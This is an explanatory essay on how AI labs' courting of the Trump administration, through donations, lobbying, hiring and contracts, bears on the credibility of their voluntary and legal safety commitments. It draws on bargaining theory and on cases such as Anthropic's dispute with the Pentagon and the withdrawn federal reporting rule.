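# Political favor-seeking by AI labs and the credibility of their safety commitments

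## What a safety commitment is and what makes it believable

The companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others, usually called labs) make public safety promises to test models before release, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, refuse certain uses. They also want government contracts and the freedom to release what they build, and many of them court the US president and administration officials. This courting may make their safety promises less believable, but it may also be what allows a lab to keep them.

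In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on the US Department of Defense using them for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If Anthropic had spent the previous year winning the president's goodwill, it might have kept both the restrictions and the contract, because officials would not have wanted a dispute with an ally of the president. Or it might have given up the restrictions without a public dispute, to keep that goodwill.

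### Terms

A *safety commitment* is a lab's stated promise to test, restrict, delay, disclose or refuse something in order to reduce harm from its models. *The executive* means the head of government and the offices under that person's direction, while *company leaders* are the people who run a lab. *Favor-seeking* covers donations, praise, hiring, deals and policy positions meant to win the executive's goodwill, such as paying for a president's pet project. *Appeasement* is favor-seeking done to avoid punishment, usually by giving up something the executive objects to, as when a lab deletes a restriction after an official threatens its contracts.

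Political favor is valuable because the executive branch can reward and punish at its discretion. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

*Independent oversight* means that labs are checked by bodies that neither the labs nor the executive can easily silence or replace. Few bodies fully meet that description. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is a division of the Commerce Department with some independence. In November 2026, when the center had been renamed and its acronym was CAISSI, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The request makes the center easier for the White House to steer, even if it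 changed no test results.

### Four forms of commitment

Safety commitments differ mainly in who can punish a breach. At the weak end is the bare pledge, a public statement with no contract or statute behind it. The best-known pledges date from July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under it the companies were to:

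- attack their own models to find dangers before release (red-teaming), with outside help;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
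- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues took effect, and the White House described them as a first step toward binding obligations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

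Almost nobody could punish a company for breaking the 2023 White House commitments. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of them called for third-party oversight without naming who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023) concluded that probably no one could enforce the commitments directly, because they were neither statutes nor regulations.

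*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the fullest study of compliance. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, where the average was about 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit only the lower figure.) Every company reported its models' capabilities, though the researchers note that the market already rewards such reporting. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

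These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit for it. They also can't show whether a company acted because of the pledge or would have done the same without it. Still, nobody had set up any way to monitor the pledges, and outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

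A published *safety framework*, a lab's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, gives outsiders more to check. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the lab must have certain security measures in place or stop. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the scores are low not only because some criteria are impossible to meet.

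Much of the problem was the wording. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall at every lab together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had also grown weaker between versions without a clear justification. The lab writes the framework, judges its own compliance and may change the terms alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this circularity in voluntary commitments generally. In February 2026, Anthropic used that freedom to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

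A *usage restriction* is a contract term or policy that forbids customers, including governments, from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic's two restrictions were of this form. Unlike a pledge, a contract has another party who can go to court, but when the customer is the military, that party is the executive branch, which may itself want the restriction removed. The people whom a ban on mass surveillance protects did not sign the contract and may never see it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of military dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that its publisher, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

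The strongest form of commitment is a legal duty, because a legislature sets the penalty and the lab cannot repeal the law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a lab's own framework, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. A law can also benefit the labs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model with two developers, one that builds a general system and one that adapts it for a particular market. Each would invest more in safety if it could count on the other to do the same, but neither can. In some cases a legal minimum solves this problem, giving both developers higher returns and making the product safer, so rational developers would ask for regulation. But in the same model, a minimum that is set too low and applies only to the adapting firm can lead the general developer to invest less, leaving the product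 less safe than it would be with no rule.

### Binding oneself

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would leave its maker worse off than keeping it. The idea comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that bargaining power often comes from giving up freedom of choice visibly and permanently. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, so merely insisting on $16,000 achieves nothing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take the offer seriously.

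Promises work in the same way. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is one of a corporation's legal privileges, because without it nobody could safely lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it.

He also examined how such devices fail. The seller can find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet, because a contract binds only as long as whoever can release the promisor chooses not to. Likewise, a lab and a defense ministry can delete a restriction from their contract as soon as both want it gone. Staking one's reputation works only if the public can see both the promise and whether it was kept. Any room for judgment in the terms also weakens a commitment because everyone can foresee the excuse, so by that standard a promise qualified by "as appropriate" is barely a commitment.

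Schelling also saw that being unable to give something up can protect a person from threats. A compulsory secret ballot makes it hard for a voter to sell his vote, but it also protects him from coercion, because he can't prove how he voted. Likewise, an official gains little by threatening a lab that has no legal power to drop a safeguard, but the threat is worth making if the safeguard is only the lab's own policy, which the lab can change.

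More recent work applies this thinking to AI. Researchers at CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 about signals that governments and companies can make believable by exposing themselves to a loss. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means raising the penalty for breaking a promise later while losing nothing if one keeps it. They see two difficulties. The gain from breaking the promise may grow until the penalty looks trivial, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. They are writing about states, but both difficulties also apply to a lab whose revenue multiplies within a few years, and the second applies to any administration whose goodwill a lab relies on.

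### The lab's promise and the executive's promise

A lab that seeks the executive branch's favor has promised the public that it will take certain precautions. It also relies on a promise from the executive branch, usually unstated, that a friendly company won't be harmed. If the lab needs that protection to keep its commitment to the public, the commitment is no more reliable than the executive branch's promise.

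Rulers have trouble making such promises because they are powerful. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast (1989) argued that a ruler can commit himself either by building a record of good behavior or by accepting rules that leave him no room to break his word. They found the first very rare. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but when war threatens his survival, he cares much less about future loans and is more tempted to default.

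In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. The courts gave lenders little protection because the king could remove judges at will, and the Stuart kings openly dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

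North and Weingast concluded that lenders trusted the Crown more after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because its power was more limited. It now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer fire judges for their rulings. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s.

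Historians who dispute parts of this account argue that the main reforms came gradually before 1688 and that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) responds by pointing to a different set of constitutional reforms. This dispute over which limits on the Crown mattered, and when they took hold, does not undermine the argument that a ruler's promise has little credibility while he can change it alone.

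Congress and the courts constrain an American president far more than anyone constrained James I, but mainly where the law gives a company a right. A lab has no legal right to a president's goodwill, so it cannot sue if a favor it expected never comes. The lab also gives its donation or concession now, hoping for protection later, and the executive can withdraw that protection.

### When a lab keeps its promise

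A simple inequality brings these considerations together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works above. A lab keeps a promise when

pS + R ≥ G + E

Here *p* is the chance that someone punishes a breach, *S* is the penalty, *R* is the reputation the lab would lose, *G* is what it would gain by breaking the promise, and *E* is the punishment it would face from the executive for keeping the promise. *R* does not depend on *p* because we assume the public learns of a breach even when no authority acts on it. In every row of the table, *S* is 120, *R* is 60 and *G* is 100.

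| Situation | p | E | pS + R | G + E | Does the lab keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive is indifferent | 0.5 | 0 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| The executive is indifferent; connections weaken enforcement | 0.2 | 0 | 84 | 100 | No |
| The executive is hostile to the promise | 0.5 | 40 | 120 | 140 | No |
| Favor softens the hostility | 0.5 | 10 | 120 | 110 | Yes |
| Favor softens the hostility and weakens enforcement | 0.4 | 10 | 108 | 110 | No |

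If the executive does not care about the promise, favor has no threat to remove and can only weaken the promise, by making punishment for breaking it less likely. If the executive is hostile to the promise, favor can lead the lab to keep a promise it would otherwise break. In the last row, favor lowers the executive's punishment for keeping the promise by 30 and the expected penalty for breaking it by only 12. This makes the promise easier to keep, but the lab still breaks it, by a margin of 2. With E at 10, the lab keeps the promise only if the chance of punishment for breaking it stays above roughly 0.42.

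*p* and *E* are also hard to change separately. If the agency that would punish a breach answers to the executive, an official who decides to be lenient with a friendly lab may well be lenient in both respects. Outsiders can see the donation and the dinner at the White House but not what either side understood by them, so they may stop believing a promise that the lab has strong reasons to keep.

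People disagree about which term political favor changes more. Those who think favor-seeking erodes safety commitments expect it to affect mainly *p*, while those who think it protects them expect it to affect mainly *E*. Others think neither term matters much compared with *G*, which depends on what a lab's competitors are doing.

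## The case that favor-seeking erodes safety commitments

Most people who make this case are campaigners, investigative reporters or scholars of authoritarian government. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, connects the push to cancel state AI laws with companies "cozying up to the Trump White House with donations for his garish ballroom", spending on elections and hiring lobbyists. In September 2026 Freddy Brewster of The Lever, an investigative news site, linked the end of a federal AI rule to gifts to Trump's political machine. He described the pattern as "money in, regulations out", according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

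People who argue that favor-seeking erodes safety commitments describe four steps. First, officials become less likely to punish a friendly lab for breaking a promise. Second, the lab avoids offending those officials because it could lose their favor. Third, the lab gradually adopts the officials' definition of "safety". Fourth, outsiders can no longer tell whether the lab is acting for safety or for political reasons.

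### The donations

MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting Trump, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to spend on elections. Using federal election filings, The Lever listed these gifts to it from people and companies connected to AI labs:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | $5 million |
| March 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who invested in OpenAI | $9 million combined |
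| June 2025 | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | $25 million combined |

These add up to $44 million, somewhat less than the figure in Raw Story's headline, and none of it came from a lab's own account. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* that technology leaders also gave to Trump's inauguration fund, visited him at Mar-a-Lago and attended White House dinners.

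*Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025. The Brockmans supplied almost a quarter of that total. The cryptocurrency industry gave on a similar scale. The exchange Crypto.com was the next largest donor, with $20 million, followed by the investor Konstantin Sokolov, with $11 million, according to The Decoder.

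Brockman wrote in a New Year's Eve post, quoted by Field, that the couple's contributions reflected support for "policies that advance American innovation" and for dialogue between government and the technology sector. He also praised the administration's willingness to engage directly with the AI community. He called the couple single-issue donors focused on AI, according to a Vanity Fair profile cited in InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026).

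Brockman cares about both policy and access, as Andreessen and Horowitz did when they endorsed Trump in July 2024. They attacked Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency. But in *ai policy*, a series of posts on Techdirt, Mike Masnick finds it more telling that they spent so long complaining that Biden wouldn't meet with them.

The Brockmans gave another $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group also bought ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Some OpenAI employees saw the gift as the leadership's attempt to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. OpenAI also wrote that no outside political group spoke for it. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told staff in June 2026 that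 he had no plans to pay a second $25 million that the group was expecting, because it had become a distraction. A month later, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Anger among a lab's own staff is one of the few penalties for favor-seeking that no official can waive, but in this case it did not affect the gift to the US president's own super PAC.

### Less to fear and more to lose

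An agency that answers to the president has little reason to open a case against the president's friends. Public Citizen found that the Trump administration had dropped a third of pending enforcement actions against technology companies, 404 Media reported, halting nine investigations and dismissing or withdrawing 38 other actions. The companies involved had spent $1.2 billion on political contributions since 2024.

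This fits the argument but does not prove it. Three-quarters of the 165 companies that benefited were outside the technology industry, so the administration may be enforcing less against everyone. One of the dropped investigations concerned Meta's alleged misuse of customers' financial data, which has little to do with AI safety promises. A proper test would compare connected firms with similar unconnected ones, as economists have done in other industries.

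Favor may also help labs get rid of state enforcers, whom the president doesn't control. State laws are the main source of binding safety duties for American labs, and OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53. Trump's AI Action Plan called for withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* attributes the industry's influence partly to more than $1 billion of spending. If labs used their influence to get state laws voided, the damage would last longer than that done by a lenient official, whose successor could start enforcing the law again.

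In the second step, a favored lab becomes cautious because the executive branch can take back the benefits it gives. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says favored companies receive large government contracts, faster permits and little antitrust enforcement. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which the Pentagon punished for keeping its usage restrictions.

Favor can protect a lab from punishment and still leave it with too much to lose by keeping a safety promise. In the previous section's inequality, which uses invented numbers, the lab kept its promise once favor had cut the executive's punishment, *E*, from 40 to 10, because breaking it would have gained the lab 110 and lost it 120. Suppose the same favor has also brought the lab contracts worth 15, which it would lose by keeping the promise. *E* is now 25, so the lab breaks the promise because the gain from doing so is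 125 and the loss is still 120.

Direct evidence of this caution is hard to find because a lab that decides not to object leaves no record. Public positions offer some clues. The Intercept (2025) described an industry that had recently asked Congress for more regulation and then chose to partner with the administration in pursuit of "global AI dominance". Fear of offending the president could explain that change, but so could the simpler fact that companies like having fewer rules. The change did not last, and the donations did not silence the industry. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by September 2026 technology leaders were calling for regulation that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to pass.

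### Whose safety

A lab might keep every promise it made and still protect the public less if the meaning of those promises changes. *From oversight to coercion*, a June 2026 essay by the philosopher Michael Gregory, argues that authoritarian governments often control technology without direct censorship, by discrediting protections they dislike so that keeping them hurts companies.

Gregory's main example is Trump's "Preventing Woke AI" order of July 2025. In his reading, the order made basic ethical protections a political liability by labeling them "woke", though it did not change what companies were allowed to do with their products. Government contracts add to the pressure. He cites work by the Brennan Center, a legal policy group, on how the government uses terms such as "biased" to disqualify companies that maintain civil rights protections. A company can then remove a safeguard and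 describe the removal as a correction.

Gregory thinks favor-seeking leads to a series of small compromises that move the definition of safety "away from the public and toward the state". He writes that safety teams still do rigorous work and companies describe their commitments honestly, but that the commitments now serve the government. For instance, a lab that had promised to test for "serious misuse" might put more effort into checking whether foreign spies could steal its model, and stop checking whether a police force could use it to track protesters. It would still be testing for serious misuse, so nobody could point to a breach.

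Gregory's evidence is weaker than his explanation. He mentions the loss of OpenAI's Superalignment team and Microsoft's ethics unit, but those cuts came in 2024 and 2023, while Biden was president. His main example, Anthropic, suffered for refusing the government, which is coercion more than favor-seeking. Palantir, the data company that he says embraced the government's terms from the start, built its business on government surveillance and military data, so it is weak evidence of how a lab with strong commitments might lose them.

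The executive's definition of safety can also change quickly. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model had officials reconsidering about a year later. A lab that took its definition from the White House would have had to make it more cautious within that time. Deference therefore doesn't always make a lab less careful, but it does make the lab's standards depend on officials' changing views. The name of the federal testing center has changed with those views, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026, according to PBS News.

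### What outsiders can infer

A lab's credibility depends on what outsiders can conclude from its behavior. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a lab takes safety seriously. Suppose also that serious labs delay a risky release 80 percent of the time and other labs do so 20 percent of the time. If this lab delays a release, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 86 percent.

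Now suppose the White House sometimes asks for delays, and labs that want its goodwill comply. Serious labs now delay 90 percent of the time and the others 70 percent. The same delay raises the estimate to only about 66 percent. Even if the lab delayed for good reasons, the delay has lost most of its value as evidence.

Published rules would let outsiders see whether a lab was legally required to delay or chose to. But Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes company-specific interventions with few published standards. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank,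 as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". If he is right, a lab's trouble with the government might reflect its politics more than its models.

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI's Brockman and five other technology leaders signed an AI safety accord with Trump, promising to accept independent audits and to prevent AI from gaining unexpected access to computer systems, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) contrasted his signature with his money for Leading the Future, which opposes state AI rules. Brockman could consistently want audits and dislike state laws. But he had also given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, so outsiders have reason to wonder how hard either man would press the other to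 honor the accord. Naming the auditors and publishing their findings would help address that doubt.

### The reporting rule

The Lever's case against the donors concerns a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on September 11, 2024. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required regular reports from any American company that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or that acquired a computing cluster above a certain size. Few if any models in use at the time had needed that many operations. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

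Every quarter, these companies would have told the bureau what they planned to do in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which they had to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered:

- the security of the training process;
- who held the model weights and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, with any measures taken in response.

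The tests of interest included whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

The bureau would have kept the answers confidential. The rule set no safety standard and gave the bureau no power to approve or block a model. But the rule would have given the government a regular way to check promises about testing and security, including the protection of model weights, about which most companies had disclosed nothing. It could have raised *p* in the inequality, because an official must learn of a breach before punishing it.

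Brewster quotes officials as saying the rule was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents" that could injure or kill people. Those words are in the proposal, but in a passage about whether the military and its suppliers could rely on products containing AI. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a broader public justification, saying the information would be vital to ensuring that the technology met strict standards of safety and reliability.

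OpenAI and AI investors opposed the requirement and began giving millions to Trump's campaign, according to *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, a French summary of The Lever's article. After he won, they gave more. In December 2025, less than three months after the Brockmans' gift, the administration formally withdrew the rule.

### Did the money kill it?

The dates do not show that it did. The rule carried out an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation immediately halted the order's main safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Of the $44 million in the table, $39 million arrived after that day.

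Tools for Humanity gave the remaining $5 million after Trump had decided to scale back Biden's order. Fortune (2024) reported his plan on December 10, 2024. Resistbot's campaign petition, *Investigate the Pay-to-Play Killing of AI Safety Rules*, nevertheless calls the affair "textbook pay-to-play corruption" because Trump signed his order nine days after the gift.

The campaign money of 2024 may have bought that decision, but Andreessen and Horowitz, at least, seem to have donated in response to policy. They endorsed Trump, who already suited them, two months before Commerce proposed the rule, and gave Biden's approach to AI as a main reason. In an interview excerpted by Mind Matters, Andreessen said that when the Biden administration threatened AI as it had threatened cryptocurrency, "we realized we had to get involved in politics".

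The delay in withdrawing the rule leaves some room for The Lever's suspicion. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to write the rule, but the Commerce Department still had the relevant powers under the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. It could have kept some version of the rule, and it waited almost eleven months before withdrawing it. If officials were still undecided in September 2025, the Brockmans' $25 million might have influenced them. Showing this would require a memo, a draft or a witness from those months. If Trump dropped similar Biden-era rules just as readily in industries that gave him nothing, the AI donations probably made no difference.

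Defenders of the donors can therefore say that the donors gave money to keep a known policy in place, as political donors usually do. MAGA Inc. was raising money to help Republicans keep control of Congress in 2026, and a donor who liked the administration's light regulation had an obvious reason to contribute. On this view, there was no bargain, and the gifts show only what the donors believed.

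Even if the donors had bought the policy, it did not last. By the spring of 2026 the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, possibly involving the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* pointed out that this went further than the voluntary testing under Biden. It quoted Dean Ball, who had written Trump's original AI policy, calling the trend "worse than the direction of AI policy under the Biden administration". Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that in June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were making the same complaint.

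A more modest version of the erosion argument still holds, because it does not depend on the money having changed any official's mind. In 2023 OpenAI promised to share information about risks with governments. A year later it opposed a rule that would have made a form of that sharing compulsory. In Schelling's terms, OpenAI had a chance to bind itself and argued against doing so, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the promise less.

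OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and a leak could have helped thieves or competitors. The paperwork is a less convincing objection, because the bureau estimated that it would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

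## The case that favor-seeking protects safety commitments

AI companies learned from Anthropic's troubles that it helps to be on good terms with the White House, said Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She said the Trump administration is able and willing to hurt a lab through government purchasing, supply-chain designations and export controls, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社.

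People who think favor protects safety commitments start from those powers. Suppose an agency asks a lab to switch off a filter that stops its model from tracking named people, and the lab refuses. If the president likes the company, the official in charge will probably try to settle the matter by phone, because a public fight could damage his own career. If the president has called the company an enemy, the same official might advance his career by punishing it. Keeping the same policy would therefore hurt the lab far more in the second case.

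A lab on good terms with officials can also warn them early. It knows before outsiders do when a new model has become good at breaking into computer systems, and an official who takes its calls can start protecting those systems before the model is released.

Access might also help a lab win rules that bind its rivals. Such a rule lowers *G*, the gain from breaking a promise in the first section's inequality, because competitors can no longer get ahead by being less careful. In the last row of that section's table, the lab broke its promise by a margin of 2. If a rule covering every lab cut *G* from 100 to 80, the lab would keep the promise, by 108 to 90.

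Finally, a lab that loses the government's business may be replaced by a company with weaker restrictions. In February 2026, OpenAI took over Anthropic's role at the Department of Defense within hours of Anthropic losing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). If Anthropic's restrictions were stricter than OpenAI's, the change left the public less protected.

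Any lab can use this last argument to excuse almost any concession, since it can always imagine a worse replacement. The argument works only while the lab refuses something the replacement would allow. If the lab drops its restrictions to keep the contract, the public gains nothing from its staying.

### What the lab leaders said

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening officials into passing rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that his company and the administration wanted "the same thing": AI that benefits Americans and keeps the country ahead.

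He listed the company's ties to the government. Anthropic had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense and was offering Claude across the federal government for $1. It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had discussed AI with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. The company had set up an advisory council that included former senior Trump officials.

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes this as groveling. The tone was friendly, but Amodei kept the positions that Sacks had attacked. He defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1. He also defended the company's support for California's SB 53, noting that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said he had proposed a national standard months earlier.

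Sam Altman has been warmer toward Trump. At the White House in January 2025, while announcing the Stargate data-center project, he told the president that the companies involved couldn't do it without him. Altman was thanking Trump for help with construction, which had little to do with safeguards.

Altman's good standing did not stop him from asking for rules. In September 2026 he and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI needed a global rulebook. But his requests have been inconsistent. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's recent lobbying with Altman's early visits to Washington, when he supported broad regulation.

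### Engagement and appeasement

Favor-seeking becomes appeasement when a lab gives up the disputed safeguard. Anthropic's $1 offer cost it revenue but removed no restriction on how the government could use Claude. Dropping the ban on mass surveillance to keep the defense contract would have been appeasement, even if Amodei had never praised Trump.

Some favors are harder to classify. Amodei answered the charge of "woke AI" by citing studies of political bias and reporting progress toward political neutrality. Neutrality may be a good goal, but a lab that moves staff from testing for dangerous capabilities to answering an official's complaints about bias gives up some protection without deleting any rule. Praise can also have drawbacks. The Action Plan that Anthropic praised also called for penalizing states with strict AI rules like the one Anthropic supported in California.

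Engagement can also make later appeasement more tempting. The $200 million agreement required no announced concession when Anthropic signed it, but it gave the Pentagon something to take away. A lab that wants to keep its restrictions therefore has reason to avoid depending on the contracts its goodwill brings.

Anthropic's overtures to the administration did not protect it for long. Amodei met administration officials in December 2025 to repair relations (Jones 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). On February 13, 2026, the company added Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, but it lost its Pentagon role two weeks later.

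Defenders of favor-seeking can answer that Anthropic started too late. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had annoyed Trump officials by hiring several former Biden staffers. It then nearly hired a Republican to run government relations, but promoted someone from within instead. This explanation is reasonable, but if defenders explain every failure by saying the lab should have courted the president more, no failure can count against their view. A fair test needs a lab in good standing to refuse something the executive badly wants.

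### Lobbying and hiring

Both labs greatly increased their federal lobbying in 2026, though Meta and Google still spent more:

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the same quarter a year earlier, Anthropic had spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025.

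OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO. That increase implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only $4.4 million for the same three companies. POGO may have counted payments that Stan's figures leave out, so its total does not belong in the same table as those figures. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

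In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defense purchasing and AI in health care. They met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, Commerce and Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. The lists do not include the companies' positions, so a lobbyist who works on "safety standards" may want stricter ones or none at all.

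Despite this spending, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and its models went offline as a result. OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, also faced a delay to its latest model but negotiated a release. Anthropic probably spent more because it was in trouble, so the totals can't show whether lobbying reduced the punishment.

Both labs also hired people who had worked for Trump:

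| Person | Post under Trump | New post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff, first term | Anthropic's board | February 2026 |
| Dean Ball | Helped shape AI policy, including the AI Action Plan | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team | Announced June 2026 |
| Sihao Huang | Led the AI team at the White House science office | Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy | September 2026 |
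| Thomas Lind | AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director | Cybersecurity and strategic risk at OpenAI | By early October 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization | Announced November 2026 |

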